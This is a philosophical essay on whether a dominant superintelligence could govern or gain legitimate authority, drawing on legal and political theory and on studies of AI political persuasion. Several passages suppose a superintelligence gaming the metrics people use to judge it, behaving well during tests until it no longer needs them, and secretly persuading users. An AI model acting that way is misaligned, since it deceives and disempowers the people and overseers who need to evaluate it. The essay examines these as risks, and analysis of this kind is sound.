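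The open ruler's weaknesses come from its ability. Austin thought it impossible, and useless, to frame a separate system of duties for every individual. A superintelligence could do it, and might see a use for it. It could give each driver a personal speed limit that changed with the weather, the traffic and how well he had slept. One could reply that the general rule is still to drive no faster than is safe, and that the personal limit only applies it. But the driver could not work out the limit for himself, or tell whether the machine had used the same rule to calculate his neighbour's. The rule would still be general in form, but people could no longer check that official action matched it.

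For Fuller, that match matters because government by law involves reciprocity. The ruler in effect assures citizens that if they follow the published rules, it will apply those rules to them. Fuller thought that if the ruler breaks this bond completely, citizens' duty to obey has no basis left. A dominant superintelligence could give this assurance and honour it for centuries, but people would have no way to make it do so.

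When Fuller revised *The Morality of Law* in 1969, he used reciprocity to distinguish law from managerial direction. A manager directs subordinates to achieve the manager's purposes, whereas laws mostly give citizens a settled framework for pursuing their own purposes and dealing with one another. Managers also need instructions that are public, clear, consistent, possible to follow and reasonably stable, or the work will go badly. But a manager may depart from a general instruction whenever it suits the job, and the staff cannot justly complain that he broke his own rule. The ban on retroactive rules hardly comes up in management, because a manager has no reason to order someone to act in the past.

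A superintelligence that published its rules could either rule by law or manage humanity. If it prohibited violence, enforced contracts and set taxes, it would be ruling by law. If it assigned everyone a job, a home and a daily schedule to serve a plan of its own, it would be managing humanity, however clearly it published the schedules. Its courts and punishments might look much the same in both cases.

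Hart accepted that control by rules has to meet conditions of this kind, because people cannot follow rules they cannot know or understand. He denied that the conditions make law moral, since they are "unfortunately compatible with very great iniquity". In a 1965 review of Fuller's book, he compared them to the principles of poisoning. A good poisoner avoids poisons that make the victim vomit, but nobody would call this the morality of poisoning. The legal philosopher John Gardner sides with Hart on the main point, holding that law ought to meet Fuller's requirements but that a system does not have to meet them to count as a legal system.

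Fuller's best evidence against this reply was that wicked governments often find the requirements inconvenient. In *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, Fuller (1958) recalled that the Nazi regime passed statutes to legalise killings that had already happened, and that there were repeated rumours of secret laws. This shows that tyrants have reasons to break the requirements, but Hart could still be right that a careful tyrant could keep them.

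On the efficacy view, the eight requirements are only conditions for controlling people effectively by rules, so they bind a ruler only while it needs rules. Human rulers have always needed rules because they cannot supervise every citizen. A superintelligence perhaps could, and it might find it more efficient to stop people directly than to tell them what it wants. The efficacy view may therefore be right about what law is and still give people little comfort, since it gives a dominant machine no reason to use law at all.

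### Firms as governments

Fuller's distinction also raises the possibility that managing people is a way of governing them without law. Elizabeth Anderson defends this view in *Private Government* (2017), where she argues that government exists wherever some people have the authority to give others orders, backed by sanctions, in some part of their lives. A state is a government in this sense, and so is a firm that decides when its staff may talk, what they wear and whether they may go to the toilet, and can demote or dismiss them if they disobey. A government is private when those under it have no say in how it runs and its rulers treat their decisions as none of their subjects' business.

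Anderson shows that this use of the word is old. In 1776 John Adams joked in a letter to his wife, Abigail, that the struggle with Britain had loosened the bands of government everywhere, among children, apprentices, students and slaves. Adams evidently thought of parents, employers and slaveholders as governing, whereas Aristotle and Rousseau insisted that mastery differs from political rule. Anderson's definition fits Adams's usage. It describes government from the position of the governed, who have to do what someone else tells them or suffer for it, whatever the orders are for.

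She also describes the ordinary American workplace as if it were a society. Nearly everyone in it has a superior whom they can neither elect nor remove, and whose orders can change without notice or appeal. The description sounds like a communist dictatorship. Such a society would fail several of Fuller's requirements, but it would be odd to conclude that nobody in it was governed.

The main reply is that employees can leave. The economists Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz argued in 1972 that a firm has no more authority over a worker than a customer has over a grocer. The customer can tell the grocer which tuna to sell him, and either can stop dealing with the other. Anderson answers that this is like saying Mussolini was no dictator because Italians could emigrate. The economist Tyler Cowen replied in the same book that competition for workers gives firms good reason to treat them well.

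For Cowen, the right to leave restrains the boss. This may well be true, but a boss who is restrained still rules, and Anderson accepts that a right to emigrate can make governments behave better. In their grocer comparison, Alchian and Demsetz instead take the right to leave to mean that there was never any authority, only a series of bargains. That is most plausible for a software engineer with three other offers, and much less plausible for a cleaner who would lose her visa if she resigned.

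Nobody could resign under the open ruler, because its territory would be the whole Earth. It might divide the world into regions with different laws and let people move between them, which could make life a great deal better. But it would still write every region's laws and could close any region, so moving would be more like transferring to another branch of the same firm than like quitting. Anyone who thinks firms don't govern because workers can leave could not use that reason to deny that the open ruler governs. The lack of an exit does not make a power a government by itself, since a landslide can trap a village without ruling it, and so it matters only where someone is already giving orders.

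The open ruler makes law by Austin's test. It also meets Hart's test if its officials accept its rules as shared standards, and Fuller's if it follows the rules it has published. If it fails those two stricter tests, it still governs in Anderson's sense, like a boss whose workers cannot quit. The hidden guardian and the indifferent power give no orders, and the universal adviser enforces none, so these three govern only if government can exist without commands.

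## Governing by shaping choices instead of giving orders

The French philosopher Michel Foucault used the word "government" in a sense that does not depend on commands. As Foucault explained in *Governmentality* (1978), people in sixteenth-century Europe asked how to govern themselves and their children, and perhaps only last how a prince should govern a state. One writer of the time, Guillaume de La Perrière, held up the king of the bees as a model because it ruled the hive without a sting. (The ruler of a hive is really a queen, and she does have a sting, which she uses mainly on rival queens.)

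Foucault (1982), in *The Subject and Power*, described power as acting on other people's actions. Someone who exercises power shapes the range of things others might do, as a teacher does by seating two quarrelsome pupils at opposite ends of the room. To govern in this broad sense is to "conduct conduct", a phrase that plays on the French verb *conduire*, which means to lead or drive and, in its reflexive form, to behave.

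Foucault contrasted power with violence, which acts on bodies. Guards who carry a prisoner to his cell are not governing him at that moment, because nothing depends on what he decides to do. Power can be exercised only over people who have several courses of action open to them. By this standard, the indifferent power does violence to people when it picks them up and moves them. It would be governing them only if it did so to teach them to stay away.

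Foucault meant his definition of government to include parents, priests and doctors. But it also includes almost anyone who arranges a room for other people, and it doesn't specify when influence becomes government. That depends partly on how the influence works.

### Removing, creating and arranging options

The bluntest method is to remove an option. In *Code*, first published in 1999, the American law professor Lawrence Lessig describes two neighbours in an online world. Martha grows poisonous flowers, and Dank's dog dies after eating a petal that has blown onto his land. Neighbours in an ordinary street would have to argue about who should build a fence or pay for the dog. In the online world, whoever controls the software can make the petals lose their poison when the wind carries them off, which Lessig calls coding the problem away.

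The legal scholar Roger Brownsword uses the term "technological management" for shaping behaviour by making unwanted acts impossible instead of punishing them. Lazar gives the example of Horizons, Meta's virtual world. Instead of banning users from groping one another's avatars, Meta put a four-foot boundary around each avatar so that nobody could get close enough to do it.

States use this method too. Many American cars of the 1974 model year would not start until the people in the front seats had fastened their belts, because federal regulators had left carmakers little alternative. The regulators gave orders to carmakers, but drivers just found that the car wouldn't start. Drivers hated the device, and Congress ended the requirement within the year.

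Power can also work by adding options. Two people can live together without any law, but they cannot marry unless law or custom defines marriage, and whoever defines it decides who may marry and what happens if a couple separates. Lazar compares the power to create options with Foucault's idea of government, and finds this power in social networks that suggest whom to befriend. A superintelligence could offer people a new kind of contract that was interpreted automatically, with disputes settled in seconds. If nearly everyone came to prefer it, the superintelligence would have decided how contracts work without forbidding anything.

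A designer can also keep every option and change which one is easiest. The economists Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea studied an American company that began enrolling new staff in its pension plan unless they opted out. In 2001 they reported that participation had risen from 49% to 86%, although nobody had persuaded the staff to join. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein later called such changes nudges.

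Karen Yeung, another legal scholar, uses "hypernudge" for a nudge that adapts to each person. A system builds a profile of someone, picks the message or ranking most likely to work on that person, records the response and adjusts its next attempt. Instead of the same default for everybody, a hypernudging pension form could give each employee a different one and change it every time she logged in.

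### Intermediaries and the norms they set

Lazar argues that software can exercise intermediary power, which shapes people's dealings with one another from within. Laws and walls mostly exercise what he calls extrinsic power, which sets limits but leaves people to deal with one another directly within them. A law against slander may make a dinner guest think twice, but he can still say what he likes and face the consequences. If he sends the same remark through a messaging service that blocks it, his friends never see it. He can defy the service only if its designers have left him a way to do so.

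Go-betweens have always had some of this power. In Shakespeare's *Othello*, Iago destroys a marriage by controlling what a husband believes about his wife. He can adapt his lies, but he can work on only a few people at a time. Laws, customs and languages shape the relationships of millions, but no one person can change them at will. Lazar thinks that large online services combine Iago's flexibility with the reach of a language. When Mark Zuckerberg decided to reduce the spread of polarising political posts on Facebook, he affected what people saw all over the world.

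Lazar defines governing as settling and enforcing the norms of an institution or community. This definition covers power exercised by shaping people's choices because it does not mention commands. A ruler can enforce a norm by punishing people who break it, or by redesigning the system so that they cannot break it again. Lazar uses this reasoning to claim that chatbots already govern their users.

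Lazar's claim is most convincing when a chatbot mediates between people. He defines an institution as a set of roles that people occupy in relation to one another. If a chatbot refuses to help a user deceive a stranger by posing as someone else online, it affects how one person can treat another. If it refuses to write a woman a rude limerick about her own cat, she also loses an option, but it is hard to name the institution whose norms the chatbot has enforced. Even in the first case the chatbot governs very little, much like a library that allows only pencils in its reading room, and the user can go elsewhere.

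### Pre-Emptopolis

Lazar imagines a virtual world called Pre-Emptopolis to consider government without commands in isolation. Most residents spend most of their time there, and a unified set of systems carries everything they do and say to one another. The designers have built their chosen norms into these systems so that residents cannot break them. A resident who loses his temper and tries to hit someone cannot carry out the blow, and nobody can steal virtual property. Language models check every message and stop those that break the designers' norms for communication.

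Pre-Emptopolis needs no police or punishment. It needs no law either, because law works by getting people to choose to comply, and a duty to obey would be pointless where nobody could disobey. Lazar observes that political philosophers have mostly understood authority as a right to coerce people or make laws for them, often with a matching duty to obey. That understanding implies that no question of authority could arise in Pre-Emptopolis, but residents could obviously ask what gives the designers the right to decide which actions are possible and which messages get through. They would have particular reason to ask this if the designers worked for a private company that ran the place for profit.

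Lazar concludes that the basic question is who has a right to govern, whether by coercion or by design. He thinks this right gives others a duty not to resist or interfere, rather than a duty to obey, since only some kinds of government need obedience.

The thought experiment shows more about authority than about government. A kidnapper who locks someone in a comfortable house also makes disobedience impossible, and his victim can ask what right he has to do it, but he is not a government. Pre-Emptopolis resembles a government because its designers decide how residents may treat one another, including who owns what and what they may say. If the designers instead put each resident alone in a pleasant private world, they would have just as much control but no common life to govern.

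Pre-Emptopolis also meets Foucault's condition because its residents still choose among the options that remain. If the designers left only one option, they would be moving people about rather than guiding their conduct.

Making disobedience impossible by design removes two protections that law gives people more or less by accident. A legislature that wants people to follow a law voluntarily has to tell them about it, which allows them to criticise it. People can also break the law in public and invite others to join them. Lazar compares these protections to the fairness of insurance. Because nobody can predict who will be unlucky, the lucky help to pay for the unlucky, even if no insurer cares about fairness. Accurate predictions would end this arrangement unless someone deliberately preserved it. Similarly, a ruler who can control people by design has no practical need to tell them the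 rules or leave them room to resist. American drivers got rid of the seat-belt device because they knew it was stopping their cars.

Lazar doubts that existing technology or its likely extensions could produce a perfect Pre-Emptopolis, because software always has weaknesses that someone can exploit. A dominant superintelligence could come much closer, and it could also remove options in the physical world.

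### How far current AI changes minds

Software that cannot remove an option may still persuade people not to take it. Most of the evidence on how well AI does this comes from studies that pay people to talk with a chatbot. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of 19 models on 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale before and after talking with a model for about nine minutes. Compared with a control group, the average persuasive set-up moved opinion by 9.4 points. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move it by 15.9 points. In a follow-up with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained after a month.

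The models were most persuasive when they produced many factual claims. In the most persuasive set-ups, almost 30% of those claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. Giving a model information about its listener added less than half a point to its persuasive effect. This is evidence against the fear that software can persuade anyone by tailoring its arguments to them. It is weaker evidence about hypernudging through rankings and defaults, which can change what people do without changing their opinions.

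People's choices between candidates are harder to change than their views on single issues. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) discusses an experiment by Hause Lin and colleagues in which more than 2,300 Americans chatted with a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump for president. The conversations raised support for the model's candidate by two or three points out of 100, and about a third of this increase remained after a month. For comparison, Vargiu and Nai estimate that political advertising changes vote choices by less than one percentage point.

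AI is now better at written persuasion than human experts. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), elite debaters, including four world champions, moved opinion by 8.3 points, while AI moved it by 12.9. The debaters did no better than AI even after coaching, and matched it only when the researchers made it write as slowly and briefly as a person. Five to ten months later, AI's effect had shrunk to 1.9 points, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

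AI can also get people to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults in which AI models encouraged people to sign real petitions. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other. The approaches that changed the most minds did not produce the most signatures, and the increase in signing came mainly from people who already supported the cause. A system pursuing a particular political result might therefore do better by getting existing supporters to act than by persuading opponents.

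In all these studies, the persuasive conversation was certain to take place. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when it might not. They built a chatbot for everyday use, and 3,160 registered voters in three American states used it for a month before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. This moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely opinions vary), compared with 0.36 for a single openly persuasive conversation. On a question about paying everyone $1,500 a month, the secret campaign shifted support by about one percentage point and the open conversation by 21.

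One reason for the difference is that basic income seldom came up. Even after the researchers added prompts about the economy, 40% of the group never saw it mentioned. But users for whom it probably had more chances to come up were no easier to persuade, so the brief mentions seem to have had little effect.

These results are reassuring about a company that secretly tampers with today's chatbots, but less so about the universal adviser. Nearly everyone asks the adviser how to vote, so it would not have to slip its arguments into a conversation about something else, and it would be more like the openly persuasive chatbot. People in the experiments also returned after a few minutes to friends, newspapers and rival politicians, whereas the adviser's clients would return to people who had consulted the same adviser, and could ask it again the next day.

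### Ten million voters

A small effect on each person can decide an election. Suppose 10 million voters are evenly split between two parties, and an adviser gets 0.5% of them, or 50,000 people, to switch from one party to the other. The party they join wins by 100,000 votes, twice the number who switched, because each switch takes a vote from one party and gives it to the other.

The adviser has led only one voter in 200 to change sides. Lazar uses a similar case to show that someone can have a great deal of power over a group but very little over any individual in it.

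The one-point shift that Velez and colleagues estimated for secret persuasion would be enough. If it applied to all five million supporters of one party, 50,000 of them would switch. But the estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.6 points in the wrong direction to 3.7 in the intended one, and party loyalties are probably harder to shift than views on basic income. Opposing campaigns in an election might also cancel each other out. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even if both sides had equally good AI, the companies supplying it could tilt the contest by deciding which positions their models would argue for.

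Deciding who wins an election is still not the same as governing. The Earl of Warwick, known as the Kingmaker, helped put Edward IV on the throne in 1461. Three years later, while Warwick was negotiating a French marriage for him, Edward secretly married someone else. An adviser that swung one election and then stopped giving advice would, like Warwick, have helped choose a ruler without controlling what the ruler did. If it also drafted the new government's bills, advised ministers on which to support and advised voters on whether to keep those ministers, it would keep influencing the rules people lived under.

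### Advertisers, parents and languages

A definition of government as anything that shapes choices would be too loose to tell us much about a superintelligence, because it might also include advertisers, parents and even languages.

Parents are the easiest case to accept. When they decide their children's bedtime or whose turn it is to choose the film, they settle and enforce the norms of a small community. Calling this government in Lazar's broad sense does no harm, as long as nobody confuses a household with a state. Parents' power is very wide in scope, reaching almost every part of a small child's life, but it covers only a few people. A parking authority also governs, with power over many more people in one narrow matter. Scope therefore affects how much governing someone does, and how much it matters, more than whether they govern.

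Languages shape what people can easily say and think, but no one is in charge of them. Noah Webster came as close as anyone when he reformed American spelling in his books and dictionaries. But he could only propose spellings, and millions of other American writers accepted "color" and "center" but ignored "tung" for "tongue." Lazar can therefore say that a language has structural power without calling it a ruler.

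Powerful systems can affect politics without anyone intending it. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) examined six widely used chatbots during that year's Swedish election and found that their default outputs tended to converge on the position of the largest party, the Social Democrats. The chatbots' American and Chinese developers probably had not set out to help that party. A bias that no one has noticed is more like a feature of a language than an act of government. But once someone notices it, can correct it and decides to leave it alone, it becomes a policy, even if no one intended it at first. A superintelligence would presumably foresee most of the effects of its defaults, so it could seldom claim they were accidental.

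Advertisers mostly try to change what people buy, and have no say in how buyers treat one another. One exception is the diamond company De Beers, whose advertisements in the twentieth century helped convince Americans that a man should give his fiancée a diamond ring. De Beers was promoting an expensive norm about how people treat one another, but it could not stop a couple from marrying with a plain band or no ring at all.

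Having the final say is therefore important, although it need not be absolute. A city council governs even though a national parliament can overrule it. In 2020 Google and Apple designed a system that let phones warn people who had been near someone with COVID-19, but they did not let it send data to a central database for health officials. Lazar thinks public health authorities should have decided how to weigh privacy against tracing the disease. The French government asked Apple to relax an iPhone restriction that interfered with France's own app, and Apple did not. France could perhaps have forced Apple to comply by law, but not quickly enough to matter in a pandemic, so the two companies came close to governing on this one question.

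Being able to leave gives people some protection against such decisions. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, people whose chatbot was secretly persuading them rated it as more biased and were slightly less willing to keep using it, so a company that manipulates its users risks losing them. But this protection works only if people notice the manipulation and have somewhere else to go. The universal adviser could be subtler than a chatbot with a hidden instruction. People who left it would have to give up the best medical and legal advice in the world, and would still have to deal with everyone who stayed.

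Suppose two neighbours ask the adviser who owns the strip of land between their houses. If it recommends an answer they are free to reject, it is acting like a good solicitor. But suppose it also designed the only form the land registry accepts for claims, and the form has no box for shared ownership. The neighbours cannot legally share the strip until someone redesigns the form. The adviser has settled a norm between them without giving an order or threatening anyone. Because the adviser never uses force, the registry could discard the form, so the adviser's rule would last only as long as officials kept relying on it. This makes its government precarious, but human governments also depend on officials who could stop cooperating.

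A system can therefore govern without sovereign authority if it decides the terms on which people deal with one another and they have no practical way around its decision. The open ruler does this through its laws. The hidden guardian does it only on war and rival machines, by fixing what states can do to one another. The universal adviser governs where people have to use the options it designs, but only influences them where they are free to reject its advice. The indifferent power does not govern because it settles nothing about how people live together.

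## Authority from better judgment

A superintelligence could govern through laws or through the design of people's options without having any right to do so. The most promising argument for such a right is that the superintelligence would know better than people what they ought to do. People already accept something like this in small matters. A parent with a feverish child follows the dosing instructions on the bottle without working out the pharmacology. If a machine understood taxes and epidemics as well as the manufacturer understands the medicine, perhaps people ought to follow its instructions about those too.

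### Raz's service conception

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz developed the best-known theory of this kind in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). Twenty years later, he modified it and defended it against critics in *The Problem of Authority*. He calls the theory the service conception because it holds that a body has authority over people only if its directives serve them. The theory consists of three theses and a condition.

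The dependence thesis holds that an authority should base its directives on reasons that "already independently apply to the subjects" and that bear on what those subjects should do. Rondel (2012), in *Raz on Authority and Democracy*, gives the example of two people who take a dispute to an arbitrator. The arbitrator should decide it on the merits, not on what would suit the arbitrator.

Under Raz's normal justification thesis, one party normally has authority over another if the second would probably comply better with the reasons that apply to her by accepting the first party's directives as binding than by trying to follow those reasons directly. For Raz, reasons are facts that count for or against an action, whether or not anyone notices them, and they include duties as well as interests. A driver has a reason not to endanger cyclists even if he only cares about getting home, and a speed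 limit may help him act on it.

According to the pre-emption thesis, a directive replaces the reasons it rests on rather than being weighed alongside them. The loser in the arbitration can't treat the award as one more point in the other side's favour and then reconsider the whole dispute. On Raz's analysis, he has a reason to do what the arbitrator decided and a second reason not to act on the considerations the arbitrator already weighed.

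The independence condition limits authority based on better judgment, because it is sometimes more important to decide for oneself than to decide correctly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man called Alf, for whom a team of government psychologists could choose better friends than he would choose himself, but who should still choose his own. Raz thinks people partly create what is valuable in their lives through their own commitments, and they can't do this if someone else makes those commitments for them.

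Consent plays almost no part in the theory. Raz allows that it might give authority to a government that nearly passes the test, but a government that passes doesn't need consent. A superintelligence could therefore acquire authority over people who had never agreed to its rule.

### A hundred decisions

Suppose a woman makes 100 important decisions in a year, each with a right answer. (All the numbers are invented.) On her own, she gets 60 right. If she always follows a superintelligence's directives, she gets 90 right. If she considers each directive and follows it only when she agrees, she gets 75 right.

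The last policy beats deciding alone because the directives sometimes change her mind, but it falls short of 90 because they often don't. Suppose she and the machine at first disagree in 38 cases, and the machine is right in 34 of them. On reflection, she adopts the machine's view in half of the cases where it is right and half of those where it is wrong. In the remaining 19 cases she still follows her own judgment, and she is right in 2 and wrong in 17. If she obeyed in those cases as well, she would lose 2 correct decisions and gain 17, which would take her from 75 to 90.

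The case for pre-emption is that by checking each directive against her own judgment, she brings back many of the mistakes the directives would have prevented. Some critics reply that it can't be rational to ignore the facts of the case in front of you. Raz answers that people may disregard a directive when it is clearly mistaken, since they can recognise a clear mistake without going through all the reasons again. A tax bill for ten times her income would be a clear mistake. If all four cases in which she was right and the machine was wrong were this obvious, she could ignore those directives and get 94 right.

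The totals conceal differences between kinds of decision. Suppose her hundred decisions divide as follows.

| 25 decisions about | Right alone | Right if she always obeys | Result on Raz's theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doses of medicine | 10 | 25 | The machine has authority |
| Her share of common burdens, such as taxes | 12 | 24 | The machine has authority |
| Caring for her father, whom she knows very well | 22 | 20 | No authority: she does better alone |
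| Friendship and marriage | 16 | 21 | No authority: the choice should be hers |

So a machine that gets 90 decisions right may have authority over only 50 of them. It may also have authority over her but not over her neighbour, if the neighbour judges better than it does. Raz accepts that authority varies by decision and by person, which is why he doubts that any state has all the authority it claims. A pharmacologist, for instance, may know more about a drug's safety than the legislators who restrict it.

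This limit would protect people much less against a superintelligence, which would outperform even the pharmacologist. If it did better than everyone at nearly everything, the independence condition would have to be the main limit on its authority, and that condition has vague boundaries. Marriage seems to fall inside it and antibiotics outside, but the choice of a career or a child's schooling is much harder to place.

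Obedience also may not be the best way to use the machine's knowledge, even if its score is high. If it explained its reasons well, she might agree with it more often when it was right, and following only the advice she agrees with might give her 88 correct decisions instead of 75. Obedience would then gain her only two more. A superintelligence would presumably be very good at explaining things, so the universal adviser might be so useful that people would have little reason to accept it as a ruler.

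The score doesn't justify punishing her either. Viehoff (2016), in *Authority and Expertise*, separates a state's authority from the legitimacy of its coercion, and a reason to follow directives doesn't automatically give anyone permission to force others to follow them. The philosopher Stephen Darwall adds that even the duty may be of the wrong kind. An investor would do better by following her financial adviser's instructions, but if she ignores them, she doesn't have to answer to the adviser for it. Raz replies that a duty to follow directives need not be owed to whoever issues them. This defends the theory by limiting what it proves, which is at most that the machine would have the power to impose duties, not the full right to rule.

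Thomas Christiano raises a further objection to the theory with a case adapted from Bernard Williams. George hates the Nazis, but he agrees to run a chemical weapons factory for them because he knows he will run it badly. Following their orders slows their weapons programme more than anything else he could do. He complies better with his own reasons by obeying, so on Raz's test the Nazis seem to have authority over him, which is hard to believe. Nathan Adams suggests that an authority must also be trustworthy and accept responsibility for its power to change what people have reason to do. With those requirements, a superintelligence couldn't gain authority merely because obeying it happened to turn out well.

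### Law's claim to authority

Officials call themselves "the authorities", and they usually present the law as a set of duties rather than as useful guidance. Raz argues that every legal system claims legitimate authority, even if it has none. Kirby (2017), in *The Service Conception*, quotes Raz's version of what a government in effect tells its subjects: "We are better able to decide how you should act."

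Strictly speaking, only officials can make such a claim, since a legal system can't speak. *A Pragmatic Reconstruction of Law's Claim to Authority* finds the claim in what officials assume when they use legal language to impose duties. A judge who orders a tenant to pay overdue rent, for example, assumes that the court is entitled to settle the matter. Some critics reply that the judge claims only legal authority, with no moral element. The paper rejects this criticism but also holds that the claim doesn't prove Raz's wider theory of what law is.

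In that wider theory, Raz argues that the law could sincerely claim authority only if it were the kind of thing that could have it. People must therefore be able to find out what a directive requires without first answering the question it is supposed to settle. An arbitrator who told two neighbours to "do whatever is fair" would be no help if they disagreed about fairness. Raz concludes that people identify law by its source, such as by looking up what a parliament enacted, rather than by moral argument. A superintelligence that told humanity only to act for the best would therefore not have made a law.

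Suppose the open ruler instead published a list of consequences. Any car that exceeds 50 miles an hour will stop working for a week, and anyone who builds a house on a flood plain will lose it. The ruler would not be forbidding speeding or calling it wrong, and drivers willing to go without their cars for a week would be free to speed. If the ruler claimed nothing more, Raz would not count its list as law, however carefully people planned their lives around it.

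The ruler might still become a de facto authority, without ever seeking that reputation, if enough people believed in its right to rule. Drivers might come to treat the list as a set of duties, as people sometimes treat a parking charge as a fine.

Raz's test for legitimate authority doesn't explicitly require the authority to claim anything, but it does require directives. According to the philosopher David Enoch, an authority giving a directive must intend to give someone a reason to act, and must intend her to have that reason partly because she recognises the intention. A machine that only predicts what will happen, or quietly prevents it, isn't attempting to do this.

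### Whether people could tell

The woman with a hundred decisions has a good reason to obey only if she can tell how reliable the machine is. If, for all she knows, it is equally likely to get 90 decisions right or 30, she can expect to get 60 right by obeying, which is no better than deciding alone.

Kirby asks whether Raz's theory requires that people can reliably judge that an authority passes the test. In 2006 Raz wrote that an authority's legitimacy must be "knowable to its subjects", since people who can't tell who has authority will follow the right directives only by luck. The requirement also preserves people's reliance on their own judgment. Someone who decides to trust a map still relies on her own judgment, as long as she had grounds for trusting it.

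But in a 1998 article on political disagreement, Raz argued that a constitution based on sound principles binds citizens who mistakenly reject those principles. Nazis and religious extremists, he wrote, "are the people we need a government to control." If a government has authority only over people who can recognise that authority, it may have none over a committed Nazi.

Kirby considers several ways to reconcile the two positions. Raz might mean that people would accept the government's legitimacy after a thorough enough inquiry. Kirby answers that on subjects such as abortion, sustained inquiry has only entrenched people's views. Raz also suggests that people of normal capacities are able "in principle" to see that sound principles are justified. In response, Kirby imagines that Nozick's political theory is true and that John Rawls, whose own theory was very different, studies it carefully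 and remains unconvinced. Kirby argues that it doesn't help to say Rawls would have accepted the theory if he had started from other beliefs, because even a dog would accept it if enough about the dog were different.

Kirby concludes that Raz has to choose whether to require that people be able to recognise an authority. With this requirement, obeying an authority is consistent with relying on one's own judgment, but a government loses its authority over deep dissenters. Without the requirement, the government keeps that authority, but people may have a duty to obey a body they have every reason to distrust.

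The requirement seems more important for a superintelligence than for a human government. When a human government is in the right, at least some people can usually see this and argue with those who can't. With a superintelligence, perhaps nobody could tell. Placani (2021) finds good reasons to doubt that people can meet the requirement even for human governments.

People don't need to follow a ruler's reasoning if they can judge the results. Legislators can't reconstruct every decision of a central bank, but they can see whether inflation is near its target. Rost considers this the most promising way for a machine to gain legitimacy, but identifies two problems. First, a superintelligence might change the world so much that nobody could estimate how things would have gone without it. Second, it could predict which measures people would use to judge it, and influence those measures.

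Suppose people judged a superintelligent ruler by life expectancy and by how many of them said they were content. The ruler could raise life expectancy by stopping anyone from sailing or climbing, and raise reported contentment by making complaints embarrassing. To notice this, people would have to know whether the figures still reflected health and happiness. The ruler might be the only one able to work that out, in which case people would have to ask it. Rost describes this as a regress in which legitimacy requires an independent evaluation, the evaluation requires adequate measures, and assessing the measures requires abilities that people lack.

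The regress applies less to some matters than to others. Viehoff remarks that someone who can't make shoes can still judge whether they fit. People could also see that a bridge had stayed up or that a forecast had come true, if the system had not interfered with their evidence. They could test the system before it became dominant, while they still controlled the tests. But a system that wanted power would have a reason to behave well until it no longer needed to pass the tests, so a good early record would be weak evidence of how it would rule.

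### Guardians and experts

In *The Republic*, Plato compared a badly governed city to a ship whose sailors fight over the helm and dismiss the one true navigator as a stargazer. He wanted philosophers to rule after decades of training in mathematics, argument and practical affairs. His guardians would own no private property, so they would have little to gain from misusing their power.

Rondel finds Plato and Raz similar, even though Raz was a democrat, because both justify political power by how well its holders judge. He objects that voting has value apart from its results, since everyone takes part and every voice counts equally. Under Raz's theory, this value counts only if it helps people act on their reasons. If a superintelligence governed better than any electorate, then under that theory people would have no further reason to regret losing the right to vote, except on matters they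 ought to decide for themselves.

The American political scientist Robert Dahl made one of the fullest modern cases against guardianship, the rule of a wise minority. According to Rost, Dahl argued that no group could in practice meet the demands on guardians' knowledge and virtue, and that none had shown the necessary competence. A superintelligence could meet the demand for knowledge, so this part of Dahl's case depends on human limits. It might still not meet the demand for virtue, because it could understand exactly what people needed and not care. Dahl also distinguished delegating some decisions to experts from giving up final control. A patient who follows her doctor's orders can still change doctors, and this distinction would hold however good the doctor was.

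David Estlund, another American philosopher, grants that some people know better than others how to govern, but he calls the inference that they may therefore rule the "expert/boss fallacy". A dinner guest may be right that the host should drink less, but that doesn't entitle the guest to lock up the wine. Estlund explains why political expertise doesn't create authority by appealing to a further principle, that a justification for ruling people must be acceptable to every qualified point of view among them. Qualified people can reasonably dispute who the experts are, so no expert can justify ruling by appealing to expertise.

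Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Estlund on Epistocracy*, replies that Estlund's argument doesn't rule out every form of epistocracy, or rule by those who know best. Viehoff doubts that there is a principled way to decide whose point of view is qualified. Quong (2010), in *The distribution of authority*, argues that rule by experts involves no more authority than democracy does. A voter on the losing side also has to obey a decision she thinks is wrong, so it isn't obvious why rule by experts should be harder to justify than rule by majorities.

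The philosopher Jason Brennan reverses Estlund's question by asking who should be denied power. According to *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*, he argues that uninformed and irrational people should not have the vote. He doesn't need to claim that expertise gives anyone authority, only that incompetent people may not have power over others. But if the standard of competence rose to the level of a superintelligence, every human would fail it. That would disqualify all human rulers without giving the superintelligence a right to replace them.

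Estlund's objection still applies if the ruler really is wiser, but with less force. No reasonable person disputes that chess programs play better than people, and a superintelligence's superiority in medicine or engineering might be just as indisputable. Fabienne Peter, in *Political Authority and Expertise*, holds that sufficiently robust expertise can justify political authority, but that it is often unavailable for complex political questions. A superintelligence might provide it for many more of them. But reasonable people would probably still dispute whether it understood justice or the value of a human life, and most political decisions involve judgments about such things.

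Viehoff tries to defeat the argument for rule by experts without doubting their expertise or using Estlund's principle. He starts from the premise that expert authority exists to compensate for a person's own unreliability. It can do that for someone only if she is better at identifying the expert than at answering the questions she wants help with. Political authority also has to cover most of a community, so most people must have good reason to follow the same expert.

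People can identify experts in shoemaking and medicine by their results, even if they disagree about methods. But they can judge someone else's record of moral decisions only by comparing it with their own considered moral views. A pacifist and a soldier who judged a superintelligence by its past decisions about war would therefore probably disagree about its reliability. They could more easily agree on general virtues such as impartiality, but too many candidates have these virtues to single out an authority, and an impartial judge can still be wrong.

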